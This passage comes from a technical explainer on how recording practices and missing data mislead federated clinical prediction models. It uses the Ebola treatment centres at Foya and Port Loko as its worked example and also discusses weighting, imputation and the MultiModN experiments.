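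The linear model does not ignore the recording pattern entirely, though. Suppose 69 of the 360 recorded patients had a positive malaria test and 291 a negative one, in line with the 19% figure. A logistic regression fitted to $v$ alone then gives these probabilities of EVD:

| Malaria field | Actual share with EVD | Logistic regression on $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Negative (0) | 100% | 89% |
| Empty (0.5) | 44% | 75% |
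| Positive (1) | 100% | 54% |

Most recorded tests were negative, so the best-fitting straight line slopes downwards from them. This slope comes entirely from the recording rule, since every tested patient at Foya had EVD. A clinician who checked the sign of the coefficient would find nothing wrong, because it makes a positive malaria test count against Ebola, which seems medically sound and is also the case at Port Loko. If the developer adds an indicator column, the linear model can represent the recording rule fully.

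### What averaging does to the signal

Suppose Foya returns a coefficient of 6 on the malaria indicator and the other 11 sites return 0. With equal weights, the averaged coefficient is $6/12 = 0.5$. For any patient elsewhere who has a malaria entry, this adds 0.5 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. For a Port Loko patient with a positive malaria test, the probability of EVD would rise from 19% to 27%.

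Weighting sites by number of patients instead of equally would slightly reduce Foya's influence. Foya has 564 of the 8,386 patients in the diagnosis data, or 6.7%, so the averaged coefficient would be 0.40 and the odds would rise by a factor of 1.5. The choice matters more for a small site such as Nzérékoré, whose 137 patients give it 1.6% of the weight, compared with 8.3% under equal weighting.

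This calculation covers a single round, and what happens next depends on the other sites. If all 11 record malaria for patients with and without EVD and keep returning 0, the average stays at 0.5. But if none of them records malaria, their indicator is 0 for every patient, the coefficient has no effect on their predictions, and they send back whatever value they received. Foya then pulls the average further towards 6 in each round. If its local training reaches 6 every time, the shared coefficient after $t$ rounds is

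$$6\left(1-\left(\tfrac{11}{12}\right)^{t}\right)$$

The coefficient passes 3 in the eighth round and reaches 5.9 by the fiftieth. Roschewitz and colleagues trained for 1,000 rounds. The dilution from averaging therefore depends on other sites having records that contradict Foya's. Where no one else records the variable, one clinic's practice can set the coefficient for the whole federation. The error would not show up at the sites without entries, because the coefficient never applies to their patients. It would appear at the next clinic that joined and tested everyone for malaria.

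These calculations are only a rough guide to a neural network, where many parameters share the effect and averaging the parameters is not the same as averaging the predictions. An always-empty field also has some effect when the fill value is 0.5, because it acts as a constant input. At a site like Kailahun, where 73% of patients in the diagnosis data had EVD, training can use that input to raise the model's predictions for everyone.

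Personalisation removes the dilution. If Foya has a private output head, it can store the full coefficient of 6 there, which multiplies the odds by about 400. The private input layer that Roschewitz and colleagues designed allows something similar. It transforms each input $v$ into $(v+b)\,w$, and each site learns its own $b$ and $w$. With $b=-0.5$, the three malaria values become $-w/2$, 0 and $w/2$, so a large $w$ moves both kinds of result far from the gaps. The shared network still has to turn that distance into a prediction, but Foya's own $w$ sets how large the distance is.

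### Why hold-out tests miss it

Foya's held-out patients fall under the same recording rule as its training patients. If the researchers set aside a third of the centre's patients, about 188, then about 120 of them will have a malaria entry, and all of those will have EVD. The leaky rule will again score 84%. A larger test set would give a more precise estimate of accuracy under Foya's recording rule, which is the wrong quantity to measure.

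Testing can make matters worse, because developers use the scores to choose between models. Rockenschaub, Xian and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust prediction under missingness shifts* that selecting models by held-out performance tends to favour those that exploit the pattern of gaps in the data. A developer who compared a model that used the malaria field with one that left it out would see the first score higher and keep it. *ICYM²I* reaches a similar conclusion about whether to include an additional type of data. A naive estimate of how much the extra data help can be wrong if gaps occur differently where the model will be used.

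In the Ebola results, the mean F1 across sites on the diagnosis task was 0.773 for FedAvg and 0.867 for the personalised model. F1 for the worst-performing site rose from 0.452 to 0.790. Adjusting better to real differences between patients and learning each site's recording habits would both produce such gains. Every site calculated its score on its own held-out patients, so these figures cannot show how much each effect contributed.

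Pooling the scores doesn't help much. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and Shi) studied a method that gives each patient a set of possible outcomes, built to contain the true one 90% of the time. On GOSSIS, a collection of intensive-care records from many hospitals, the sets contained the true outcome for 90% of patients overall, but for only 82% of those with few missing values.

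In an ordinary research project, an analyst with all the records could notice that one centre's malaria column contains only EVD patients. Nobody in a federation can see all the records, and the model's parameters are not a substitute, because a coefficient of 6 could reflect either a strong symptom or a clerical rule.

### MAR or MNAR?

Whether Foya's missing values are MAR or MNAR depends on whether the diagnosis counts as observed. A statistician with the finished records counts it as observed, but a machine-learning researcher thinking about the next patient does not.

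Catoire and colleagues give each version its own condition. Write $X_{\text{obs}}$ for the inputs that a patient's record contains and $X_{\text{mis}}$ for those it lacks, and read $\perp$ as "is independent of":

- With the outcome observed, the inputs are missing at random if $R \perp X_{\text{mis}} \mid X_{\text{obs}}, Y$.
- With the outcome missing, they are missing at random if $R \perp (X_{\text{mis}}, Y) \mid X_{\text{obs}}$.

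Foya satisfies the condition for observed outcomes but not the one for missing outcomes. Even the first holds only if staff, who recorded malaria for some EVD patients and not others, did not choose by malaria status. If they entered positive tests more reliably than negative ones, the gaps would be MNAR for the statistician too.

*Rethinking GNNs and Missing Features* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by using "feature and label MAR", where the label is the outcome. In other papers, readers have to work out which version applies. In one simulation by Catoire and colleagues, whether a value is missing depends on the outcome. They call the mechanism MNAR overall, but it satisfies their condition for observed outcomes.

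Whether data count as MAR matters because many standard methods are guaranteed to work under MAR. Rockenschaub and colleagues explain why this guarantee does not extend to prediction. During training, an analyst can use the known diagnosis to account for missing values. When the model is in use, the diagnosis is not yet known, "or there would be no point in predicting". Using the diagnosis in training therefore creates a mismatch between training and use, even if the clinic's recording practice never changes.

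### When recording practices differ between sites

The theory of missingness shift covers models trained in one place and used in another where the records have different gaps. Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, introduced the problem with an example from a regional healthcare provider in the United States. Of 121,329 adults tested for covid-19, the provider's records showed 40.5% as vaccinated. Public data put the true share in the region between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many people had probably been vaccinated at pharmacies or stadiums, and the provider had no record of it. If the provider added a vaccination question to its intake form, the recorded rate would jump even if the patients were no more likely to be vaccinated than before.

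Zhou and colleagues consider a source site, where the model trains, and a target site, where doctors use it. They assume that the true values and outcomes follow the same distribution at both sites, and that only the pattern of missing values differs. Their main results depend on whether the data show which values are missing.

**With indicators.** If the model receives $R$ along with the values, and recording depends on nothing or only on facts that are always recorded ($Z$), the probability of disease given the record is the same at both sites. The sites differ only in how often each kind of record occurs, a situation called covariate shift, for which many methods exist. The proof is short. Let $S(y)$ be the total probability of outcome $y$ together with all the true values that fit what the record shows. Then

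$$P(Y=1\mid \text{record}) = \frac{P(R\mid Z)\,S(1)}{P(R\mid Z)\,S(1)+P(R\mid Z)\,S(0)}=\frac{S(1)}{S(1)+S(0)}$$

The recording rule $P(R\mid Z)$ cancels, and nothing specific to the site remains. A flexible model trained at the source site should then work at the target site, provided every kind of record found at the target also occurs at the source.

This result does not apply to Foya. If recording depends on the diagnosis, the terms in the denominator have different multipliers, $P(R\mid Y=1)$ and $P(R\mid Y=0)$, which do not cancel. Their ratio is the recording factor from Bayes' rule. Rockenschaub and colleagues state that the best predictor is guaranteed to stay the same only if gaps at both sites depend solely on observed inputs. That condition fails whenever gaps at the target site depend on the outcome.

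Without indicators that mark missing values, a gap in the vaccination records looks the same as a "no". Zhou and colleagues study the mildest version of this problem, in which values turn into zeros completely at random but at different rates in the source and target sites. Even then, a linear model can fail badly. In one of their examples, two inputs are exact copies of each other. The source site almost always loses the first copy, so the model learns to rely on the second, which the target site almost always loses. As both loss rates approach 100%, the model does no better at the target site than predicting the average outcome for everyone.

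It can also do far worse than that. In another example, the outcome is $Y = bX_1 + cX_2$ plus noise, and $X_2$ is $aX_1$ plus noise, where all the noise has a variance of 1. Take $b=3$, $c=1$ and $a=-3$. The contributions of $X_1$ then cancel, and $Y$ varies little, with a variance of 2. The source site records both inputs, and the model learns the correct coefficients, 3 and 1. The target site never records $X_1$ and stores it as 0. The model still adds $X_2$, but nothing now offsets the part of $X_2$ that comes from $X_1$, and its mean squared error is 10. Guessing the average would have given 2. In general the ratio of the two errors is

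$$\frac{b^2+1}{c^2+1}$$

and with a large $b$ and a small $c$ it has no upper limit. Each coefficient was right at the source, and the only change was that the target stopped recording one input.

The researchers built these worst cases to prove a point, and they don't show how often real models fail this way. Zhou and colleagues derived a correction for random underreporting and tested it on two American hospitals. The correction made predictions of death worse, and the AUROC at one hospital fell from 0.59 to 0.54. They note that the hospitals' patients probably differed too, and that doctors may order tests based on a patient's condition, either of which would violate the correction's assumptions.

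*Domain Adaptation under MNAR Missingness* (Stokes, Do and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to gaps that depend on unobserved facts, such as a symptom that made a doctor order a test but that no one wrote down. It shows that if gaps depend on unobserved values differently in two places, the probability of the outcome given the visible record also differs between them, and reweighting patients cannot fix this by itself. Recording can differ greatly between regions. Across 57 variables in a database of American intensive-care units, an average of about 18% of values were missing in the South and 13% in the Northeast. More than 30 of the variables had no gaps in the Northeast, compared with fewer than 5 in the South.

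Their theory still assumes that a patient's true values and pattern of gaps together imply the same risk in both places. Even this assumption fails for Foya and Port Loko. If two patients have malaria and the same symptoms, and both have a malaria entry, the one at Foya certainly has EVD and the one at Port Loko probably doesn't.

Because the pattern of gaps can help at one site and mislead at another, Catoire and colleagues argue that developers should decide in advance which of two probabilities they want. The first is the probability of disease given the recorded values and the pattern of gaps. Developers can always estimate it from past records, and it is the more accurate of the two as long as recording practices stay the same. The second is the probability of disease given the recorded values alone, which doesn't change when recording practices do. Estimating it requires assumptions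 about patients whose values weren't recorded, and in Foya's case the records cannot supply those assumptions.

### Gaps that are certain

Rubin's three mechanisms assign each value a probability of being recorded. At Foya, the probability of a malaria entry was zero for EVD-negative patients. *Structured missingness in biomedical research* (Rehák Bučková, Fraza and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "structured missingness" for systematic patterns of gaps like this, which commonly arise when researchers combine datasets collected under different rules. For example, a psychiatric study may measure symptoms in patients but never in the healthy comparison group. The presence of a symptom score then identifies a patient, just as the presence of a malaria entry identifies an EVD case at Foya. When a site omits a variable for everyone, as Kailahun did with malaria, the paper calls it block missingness.

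MNAR, the standard label for hard cases of missing data, doesn't cover a recording probability of exactly zero. As Rehák Bučková and colleagues use the term, it describes a comparison group whose members are less likely to have a symptom score, but some still do. Those few scores would show what the missing ones might look like. When the probability is zero, no such scores exist, and collecting data from more patients under the same rule won't produce any.

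The simulations of how such gaps affect imputation used two sites with 40 variables and either 50 or 500 people per site. Values were removed at random, in whole blocks, or according to the value of another variable. Several popular methods distorted the spread of the data and the relations between variables in ways the usual accuracy measures did not detect. For instance, filling every gap with the variable's mean can give a low average error even though it reduces the spread. This problem is separate from the one in hold-out testing, because the usual imputation score measures how close the filled values are to the true ones, before anyone trains a prediction model.

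Foya's records contain malaria results only for EVD patients, and about 19% of those results were positive. Any method that uses only these records to fill in the malaria field for the centre's 114 EVD-negative patients would therefore assign malaria to roughly 22 of them. If malaria was as common among EVD-negative patients at Foya as among those tested at Port Loko, where 38% had it, the true number would be about 44. Results from Port Loko could fill the gap, but Foya's records cannot show whether EVD-negative patients at the two centres had similar malaria rates.

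## Proofs and simulations: when weighting or imputation can repair the estimate

Three standard methods for estimating an association from incomplete records are complete-case analysis, inverse probability weighting and multiple imputation. A federation can run all three without pooling patient records. Each is meant to recover the regression coefficients that complete records would have given, such as the change in the log-odds of EVD associated with a positive malaria test among patients who are otherwise alike.

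### Three methods, run across sites

When software fits a regression, each patient pulls the coefficients $\theta$ in some direction, by an amount called the score, $S_\theta(Y,X,Z)$. In logistic regression the score is the patient's outcome (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability, multiplied by the patient's inputs. The fitted coefficients are the ones at which all the pulls cancel. Complete-case analysis counts only patients with complete records ($R=1$), so it solves

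$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k} R_i^{(k)}\,S_\theta\big(Y_i^{(k)},X_i^{(k)},Z_i^{(k)}\big)=0$$

The left side is a sum with one part per site, so each site can calculate its own part. When the variables take only a few values, Vazquez and colleagues need a single exchange, in which each site sends a table counting the complete records with each combination of outcome and inputs. Privacy rules typically make sites withhold counts below 6 or 11. A coordinator who received no count for EVD-negative patients with a malaria result would not know whether the site had none or a few.

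Inverse probability weighting divides each complete patient's pull by $\pi_i$, the probability that a patient of that kind has a complete record:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k} \frac{R_i^{(k)}}{\pi_i^{(k)}}\,S_\theta\big(Y_i^{(k)},X_i^{(k)},Z_i^{(k)}\big)=0$$

If a site tests 80% of its older patients and 40% of its younger ones, each tested older patient counts as 1.25 patients and each tested younger one as 2.5. Sites rarely know these testing probabilities, so they estimate them with a second regression, the weighting model, which predicts $R$ from data recorded for every patient. They then send weighted counts or sums to the coordinator.

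For multiple imputation, the sites can jointly fit a model that predicts the missing variable from the other variables, including the outcome. Each site then uses this model to draw several sets of values for its missing entries, and the federation fits the main regression to each completed dataset. Under Rubin's rules, the final estimate is the average of the resulting estimates, and its variance includes the spread between them, which reflects the uncertainty in the imputed values.

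### When complete records are enough

Vazquez and colleagues prove that complete-case analysis gives the right coefficients, with enough data, if one condition holds at every site. Among patients with the same $X$ and $Z$, the chance of a complete record must not depend on the outcome. The proof is short. Under that condition, the average pull of the complete records is

$$E\big[\pi(X,Z)\;E\{S_\theta(Y,X,Z)\mid X,Z\}\big]$$

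At the true coefficients, the inner average is zero for every combination of $X$ and $Z$, so it remains zero when multiplied by $\pi(X,Z)$. If $\pi$ also depends on $Y$, it has to stay inside the inner average, which is then generally no longer zero.

For a missing input $X$, the familiar labels do not line up with this condition:

| The chance of recording $X$ depends on | Label used by Vazquez and colleagues | Complete-case analysis |
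|---|---|---|
| Nothing | MCAR | valid |
| $Z$ only | MAR | valid |
| $X$ itself | MNAR | valid |
| The outcome $Y$ | MAR | usually biased |
| Both $X$ and $Y$ | MNAR | usually biased |

Sites can follow different recording rules as long as each rule meets the condition. Biases at different sites could also cancel out by chance, but it would be impossible to tell from the records whether they had.

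If recording depends on the outcome, weighting can remove the bias, provided every site's weighting model is correct. Weighting is unnecessary when recording does not depend on the outcome, and adding the outcome to the weighting model can then create bias.

Suppose staff record positive malaria results more often than negative ones, regardless of whether the patient has EVD. Because malaria and EVD are associated, the rate of EVD will differ between patients with and without a recorded malaria result. An analyst who notices this may include the EVD diagnosis in the weighting model. That would be correct at a site where staff decide what to record based on the EVD diagnosis, but it is wrong here. The two sites' records can look alike, so this mistake is easy to make.

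### Simulated federations

Vazquez and colleagues tested these results on simulated federations of 5 to 50 sites, with 30, 100 or 1,000 patients per site. The outcome was $Y = 1 + X + Z_1 + Z_2$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 5. According to the paper, $X$ was missing for about 60% of patients, but the printed recording formulas give 40 to 45%. They ran each set-up 2,000 times.

| Method | Bias when recording depends on $Y$ | Bias when recording depends on $X$ instead |
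|---|---|---|
| Complete cases | about 118% | under 1% |
| Weights from a model that includes $Y$ | under 4% | about 11% |
| Weights drawn at random | about 118% | under 1% |

When recording did not depend on the outcome, random weights did not harm the estimate, but weights from a carefully fitted model that wrongly included the outcome did.

One sentence in the paper calls these biases "in X", but the results table gives them for the intercept, the model's baseline. Vazquez and colleagues reported the intercept because it shows the largest bias. Its true value was 1, so a bias of 118% is an error of 1.18, about a quarter of the noise's standard deviation. The percentage would have been much smaller if they had set the intercept to 10.

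When recording depended on the outcome, adding sites did not correct the complete-case estimate. Its 95% confidence interval contained the true intercept in 9% of runs with 10 sites and in none with 30, because the extra patients narrowed the interval around the wrong value.

### Borrowing another site's weights

A small site may have too few patients to fit a good weighting model, or may choose the wrong form for it. Calibrated weighting lets sites share the coefficients of their weighting models. A site applies each of $J$ candidate models to its own patients and combines the predicted probabilities:

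$$\pi^{\text{cal}} = \tau_1\pi_1+\tau_2\pi_2+\dots+\tau_J\pi_J$$

The site chooses the multipliers $\tau$ by least squares to fit the combination to its own patients' $R$. If one candidate is correct for the site, then with enough data its multiplier will be 1 and the others will be 0. The correct candidate can come from anywhere in the federation.

Vazquez and colleagues used simulated sites to test how many donor sites' models a site should borrow. They randomly assigned each site one of ten recording rules and a form of weighting model, so few models were correct. They used the largest sites as donors. In a federation of 30 sites, the root mean square error of the intercept was about 0.22 with two donors and 0.32 with nine. With eight donors, calibration did worse than letting every site use its own weights.

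Adding more donors does harm because their models make nearly the same predictions. Least squares then can't reliably separate their contributions, and chance differences in a site's data can change the multipliers a lot. Even using two donors only matched or slightly improved on using the sites' own weights.

Calibration did much better in a simulation where half the sites followed a rule that the standard weighting model could not represent. The sites' own weights left a bias of about 28% in the intercept and 66% in the coefficient of $Z_1$, while calibrated weights left at most about 3% in any coefficient. But Vazquez and colleagues took one donor from each half of the federation, each with a correct model for its half, and a real coordinator would not know which sites to pick.

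### An application to pleural infection

Vazquez and colleagues applied the methods to 1,948 patients who received enzyme treatment for an infection around the lungs. They asked whether patients with low levels of the blood protein albumin were more likely to die within 90 days. One site consisted of five Johns Hopkins hospitals, which supplied 454 of the patients. The other consisted of 23 American and British centres coordinated by the University of North Carolina. Albumin values were missing for 2% of patients at the first site and 15% at the second.

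Complete-case analysis gave an odds ratio of 1.83, meaning the odds of death were 83% higher with low albumin. Both kinds of weighting gave 1.85. This agreement is weak evidence that the methods work, because 88% of records were complete and no one knows the true value. The complete-case odds ratio varied far more by location, from about 1.2 at Johns Hopkins to 2.1 at the other centres.

The analysis left death out of the weighting model because doctors measured albumin before anyone died. Death therefore cannot have caused a missing albumin result, but the two could still have a common cause. A patient who arrived too ill for a full set of blood tests would be more likely both to lack an albumin result and to die. Missing results would then still be associated with death, unless albumin and sex, the only inputs in the main regression, captured how ill the patient was. Something similar may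 have happened at the International Medical Corps Ebola centres, where malaria results were missing more often for patients who died.

### No weights for Foya's EVD-negative patients

Weighting relies on positivity, the condition that every kind of patient has some chance of being recorded. The proofs by Vazquez and colleagues require each site to have some complete records. For weighting, they also require the chance of a complete record to stay above some fixed positive number for every kind of patient at the site. Foya meets only the first requirement, because it has complete records but its EVD-negative patients had no chance of a malaria entry. Kailahun recorded malaria for no one, so it meets neither.

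Software may not warn of this. Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that 360 of Foya's 450 EVD-positive patients have a malaria entry. Their probability of having one is 0.8, so each of the 360 gets a weight of 1.25, and together they represent all 450. These weights look normal, but none of the weighted records represents the 114 EVD-negative patients. A weighting model borrowed from Port Loko would not help, because Foya has no complete EVD-negative record to weight.

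A near-failure of positivity also causes problems. If staff at Foya had recorded a malaria test result for a single EVD-negative patient, that patient would have received a weight of 114, and that result would have determined the estimated malaria rate for the whole group.

### The exception for logistic regression

Logistic regression can tolerate one kind of outcome-dependent recording. Let $\pi_1$ be the chance of a complete record for patients with EVD and $\pi_0$ the chance for those without it, and suppose nothing else affects recording. Bayes' rule then gives the log-odds of EVD among patients with complete records:

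$$\beta_0+\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}+\beta_X X+\beta_Z Z$$

The recording rule shifts the intercept by the logarithm of the recording factor but does not change the slopes $\beta_X$ and $\beta_Z$. Medical researchers rely on the same result in case-control studies, where they recruit a much larger share of the people with a disease than of those without it.

In a simulation by Vazquez and colleagues, recording depended on the outcome and, separately, on the two fully recorded inputs. In the complete-case analysis, the intercept was off by about 12% and every slope by less than 1%. In a federation, each site also needs its own intercept because $\pi_1/\pi_0$ differs between sites.

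The exception does not cover Foya, where $\pi_0$ is zero and the shift is infinite. If Foya has its own intercept, that intercept keeps rising, just as the coefficient on $R$ did earlier, and the result is the same as leaving Foya out. If Foya shares an intercept with the other sites, its several hundred EVD patients raise the predicted risk at every site.

### Filling in malaria results from elsewhere

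Imputation is possible at Foya only if another site supplies information about malaria in EVD-negative patients. *Imputing Missing Values with External Data* (Thiesmeier, Bottai and Orsini, 2024) provides software for this. A donor site fits an imputation model and sends its coefficients with a measure of their uncertainty. The receiving site draws coefficients from the range these imply and uses them to impute its missing values.

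Their example uses five simulated studies, one of which lacks a variable needed to adjust its odds ratio. Before they deleted the variable, the fully adjusted odds ratio in that study was 1.3. Without it, the best available estimate was 1.6. Borrowing information from one other study, with 1,334 participants, lowered the estimate to 1.5, only a third of the way back to 1.3. Borrowing from all four other studies gave 1.3. The example covers just one simulated dataset.

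The choice of donor would also matter at Foya. The table shows the results if the 19% malaria rate among Foya's tested EVD patients holds for all its EVD patients, and the rate for its 114 EVD-negative patients is taken from different places. The last column is the odds of EVD with a positive malaria test divided by the odds with a negative one.

| Source of the malaria rate for EVD-negative patients | Rate | Imputed malaria cases among the 114 | Resulting odds ratio at Foya |
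|---|---|---|---|
| Foya's own EVD-positive patients | 19% | 22 | 1.00 |
| EVD-negative patients at the Port Loko centre | 38% | 44 | 0.38 |
| EVD-negative people tested in Monrovia | 32% | 37 | 0.50 |

The first row would show no association between malaria and EVD, but only because the imputation assumed none. The other two rows assume that malaria was equally common among EVD-negative patients at Foya and at the donor site. That could easily be wrong, since malaria varies with place and season and the centres may have admitted different kinds of patients. Multiple imputation would account for the limited number of patients at the donor site, but not for the possibility that the donor site was unsuitable.

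### Federated imputation when sites differ

*Multiple imputation for analysis of incomplete data in distributed health data networks* (Chang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) compares four ways to run multiple imputation across sites. The sites can impute separately, average their imputation models, correct one central site's model with information from the rest, or exchange enough sums to reproduce the pooled model exactly.

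The methods were tested on a stroke registry in the US state of Georgia, with 67,944 patients at 66 hospitals, of whom only 13,353 had complete records. Complete-case analysis disagreed with the exact method on the direction or statistical significance of 8 of the 14 features, imputing alone disagreed on 3, and averaging on 2. The exact method needed 25,397 exchanges, while averaging needed 4,730 and imputing alone needed none. The exact method is also the least private. *Secure distributed multiple imputation enables missing data inference for private data proprietors* warns that the sums exchanged by earlier methods can leak private information.

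The paper by Chang and colleagues contradicts itself about which methods can fill in a variable that a whole site lacks, which matters for a site like Kailahun. The introduction says that only the exact method can, while the discussion says that every method can except imputing alone. The arithmetic allows such a site to use an averaged model fitted elsewhere, as Thiesmeier and colleagues do. The registry analysis did not settle the question, because Chang and colleagues first removed every hospital that lacked a variable entirely.

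Averaging models assumes that one imputation model suits every site. *D3MI* (Lian, Jiang and Long, 2026) makes this criticism of FedIMPUTE, a federated imputation method from 2025. One version of FedIMPUTE averages the sites' models. The other starts from a central site, and its software requires that site to have no missing values.

Lian and colleagues instead give each site its own intercept in the imputation model but use the same slopes for all sites. They tested this on simulated data with 15 to 20% of values missing. With 600 patients at 5 very different sites and one incomplete yes-or-no variable, their method had a typical error of 0.32. Two imputation methods that ignored the differences between sites had larger errors, 1.02 for averaging the models and 1.10 for correcting a central site's model. Complete-case analysis, which imputes nothing, had an error of 0.34, about a third as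 large as theirs.

In the Georgia stroke data, an ambulance crew's advance warning to the hospital shortened the time to a brain scan by about 21% according to the new method and about 16% according to the two older ones, but the true figure is unknown.

A separate intercept would change the assumption at Foya but not remove it. The model would estimate the centre's general level of malaria from its EVD patients, but it would use other sites' data for the difference between patients with and without EVD. Foya's odds ratio would then roughly copy the one from the site that supplied the data, about 0.51 for Port Loko or 0.38 for Monrovia, and Foya's 564 patients would seem to confirm a finding that came entirely from elsewhere.

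The method also assumes MAR, and Lian and colleagues warn that it can give biased results under MNAR. *Fed-ReMasker* (2026), another recent federated imputation method, was tested under easier conditions. Its evaluation mainly used data with values removed completely at random, and did not simulate centres that consistently lack a variable because of how they collect data.

### Sites that lack a variable altogether

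Some methods estimate the shared model without filling anything in. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Communication-Efficient Distributed Algorithm for Learning*, give the example of Alzheimer's research centres, some of which never collected genetic data. Their algorithm exchanges summaries once:

1. Each site fits a smaller regression with the inputs it has, and sends the coefficients.
2. Each site also sends a summary of how all the inputs, including the absent ones, are distributed among its patients.
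3. A lead site works out which smaller regressions a given full model would produce at each site, and looks for the full model that best matches the ones it received.

The smaller regressions don't have to describe disease correctly, because the third step accounts for what each leaves out. But the algorithm does assume that the same outcome model holds at every site and that each site has a reference sample, a random sample of its patients with every input measured. The reference sample doesn't need to include outcomes.

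Kailahun has no such sample for malaria, and Foya's malaria entries do not qualify as one because they come only from patients with EVD. Either centre could have created one by testing a few dozen randomly chosen patients on arrival, which would have been much less work than testing everyone. At Foya, the sample would also have included some EVD-negative patients.

### From an effect to a prediction

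All of these simulations measured errors in regression coefficients. A model can have correct slopes and still give a new patient the wrong risk. Suppose recording at a centre depends only on the diagnosis, with a recording factor of 4. Complete-case logistic regression gets the slopes right, but the shifted intercept multiplies everyone's predicted odds by 4, so a patient with a true risk of 50% gets a prediction of 80%. The centre could correct this by subtracting $\log 4$ from the intercept, because it can count how often it records malaria in each group.

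Missing values in a new patient's record cause a different problem. A complete-case model needs a malaria result, so it cannot make a prediction for a patient who has not been tested. The multiple-imputation methods described here cannot fill in the missing result, because their imputation models use the diagnosis, which is not yet known. A developer would have to build a second imputation model that leaves out the diagnosis, or a prediction model that leaves out the malaria result.

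Shala, Brunner and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing missing values and fragmented data to improve core and management processes*, adapted a federated training algorithm that replaces missing values with zero. They use C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation that is usually close to zero in healthy people, to show the danger of this replacement. After rescaling, a measured level of 0.01 becomes −0.4475 and a missing measurement becomes −0.4497, so the model treats an untested patient as almost identical to a healthy one.

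Their first modification lets developers choose a different fill value, and their second also limits how much incomplete records influence the parameters. On covid-19 and intensive-care data, the second was generally at least as accurate as the first. Its gain was statistically significant on the intensive-care data when many values were missing, but this accuracy does not show that the coefficients are correct.

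## Controlled experiments: removing data on purpose and testing the model

Researchers can check whether a model learns a recording practice by simulating it. They take complete records, delete some values according to a rule that depends on the diagnosis, train a model, and test it on patients whose records have different gaps. Because they know the rule, they can attribute a drop in accuracy to it, which nobody could do with the archived Ebola records.

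### Deleting one type of data from one group of patients

In *MultiModN*, Swamy, Satayeva and colleagues (2023) ran a direct test of this kind on MIMIC, a database of critical-care patients at a large Boston hospital. They selected 921 cases that each had four types of data: chest X-rays, time series from the patient's chart, demographic details, and notes on heart ultrasounds. The models' task was to diagnose cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. Some people may appear more than once among the 921 cases, which the researchers call patients, because the cases came from 45,050 records that each belong to one X-ray.

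The researchers deleted one type of data from one diagnostic class only, for 0, 10, 50 or 80% of its members, and left the other class complete. They do not name the type of data or the class. They trained two models on each version:

- P-Fusion, the comparison model, turns each type of data into a list of numbers, puts neutral values where a type is missing, joins the lists and makes one prediction.
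- MultiModN works through the types of data one after another and skips any that are missing.

Both models received the same pre-processed inputs, so they differed only in how they combined the inputs and handled gaps.

Swamy and colleagues then tested the models on complete records and on a "label-flipped" set, in which the gaps were in the other class. For example, if the training data lacked X-rays for people with normal hearts, the flipped set would lack them for people with enlarged hearts. After training with 80% gaps, P-Fusion's AUROC on the flipped set was 0.385, worse than chance. MultiModN's performance fell by about 10% and matched its performance on complete records. The results were similar for a second diagnosis, a widened central area of the chest.

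The figure of 0.385 can be compared with the result of a rule that looks only at whether the data type is missing and predicts the class that had the gaps in training.

| Share of one class with the gap | AUROC if the test has the same pattern | AUROC if the test is flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.90 | 0.10 |

P-Fusion scored well above 0.10, so it was still using some of the medical content. The middle column shows what would score well on an ordinary hold-out test. Swamy and colleagues do not report a test with the same pattern of missing data as in training, which would have measured how much that pattern improved each model's score.

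In a control experiment, 80% of one data type was deleted at random, regardless of diagnosis. P-Fusion did not collapse after training on this data, whether the test records had random gaps or none. The failure therefore came from the link between gaps and diagnosis, not from the loss of data.

On complete test records, the two models did not differ significantly, even after training on biased gaps. P-Fusion's predicted probabilities could still have been wrong, and the reported results don't include a check of them. When 80% of one class lacks a data type and none of the other does, the recording factor for having it is $1/0.2 = 5$ in favour of the other class. A model that had fully learned this factor would multiply every patient's odds by 5 on complete records, which leaves their ranking, and so the AUROC, unchanged.

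The evidence is also limited because each test set held a tenth of the data, or about 92 cases, and P-Fusion was the only comparison model. Swamy and colleagues trained a transformer, a more elaborate type of neural network, but it was no better than guessing on either heart diagnosis even with complete data, and they report no missing-data test for it.

### When would gaps switch sides?

A flipped test is close to a worst case, because all the missing values are in one class during training and in the other during testing. Two hospitals would produce this pattern only if one skipped a medical test for some healthy patients but no ill ones, and the other did the reverse.

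Milder reversals do happen. An empty malaria field was associated with having Ebola at Port Loko and with not having it at Foya. But at both centres, some patients with Ebola and some without it had empty fields, so an empty field was never conclusive.

More often, an input disappears for everyone, as when a scanner breaks down or when patients at Foya's triage have no confirmed diagnosis yet. Swamy and colleagues motivate their work with the similar case of a clinic that lacks a test because of limited resources. A model that associates a missing test with mild illness would underestimate how ill that clinic's patients are. Their experiment did not cover this case, because they never took a model trained on biased gaps and tested it on records where the gaps were random or the data type was missing for everyone. In a separate experiment without biased gaps, they withheld every combination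 of the four data types at test time and found no significant difference between the models.

The MIMIC experiment also reverses the situation at Foya, where a recorded value was certain evidence of one class and a gap was only weak evidence of the other. In MIMIC, the gap was the certain evidence, so a model that handles misleading gaps will not necessarily handle misleading entries.

### How a modular network makes a prediction

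MultiModN is an extension of MoDN, a network that Trottet, Vogels and colleagues, in *Modular Clinical Decision Support Networks (MoDN)* (2023), designed to follow a medical consultation. It makes a prediction in four steps:

1. Every patient starts with the same state $s_0$, a list of numbers that will come to summarise what is known about the patient.
2. Each variable has its own small neural network, called an encoder. When the clinician records a value $x_j$ for variable $j$, its encoder $E_j$ combines the value with the current state to produce a new one: $s_t = E_j(s_{t-1}, x_j)$.
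3. If a value is missing, its encoder does not run, and the state stays as it was.
4. Each diagnosis $d$ has a decoder $D_d$, another small network, which turns the state into a probability: $p_t(d) = D_d(s_t)$. A decoder can run at any point in the consultation.

After recording a child's age and temperature, for instance, a clinician can see a probability of pneumonia, and then how it changes when the breathing rate is added. To make these early predictions usable, the training loss sums the errors after every step, including those made before any value is known. It also includes a penalty for how far each encoder moves the state, $\lVert s_t - s_{t-1}\rVert^2$ (up to a constant), to discourage unnecessary changes.

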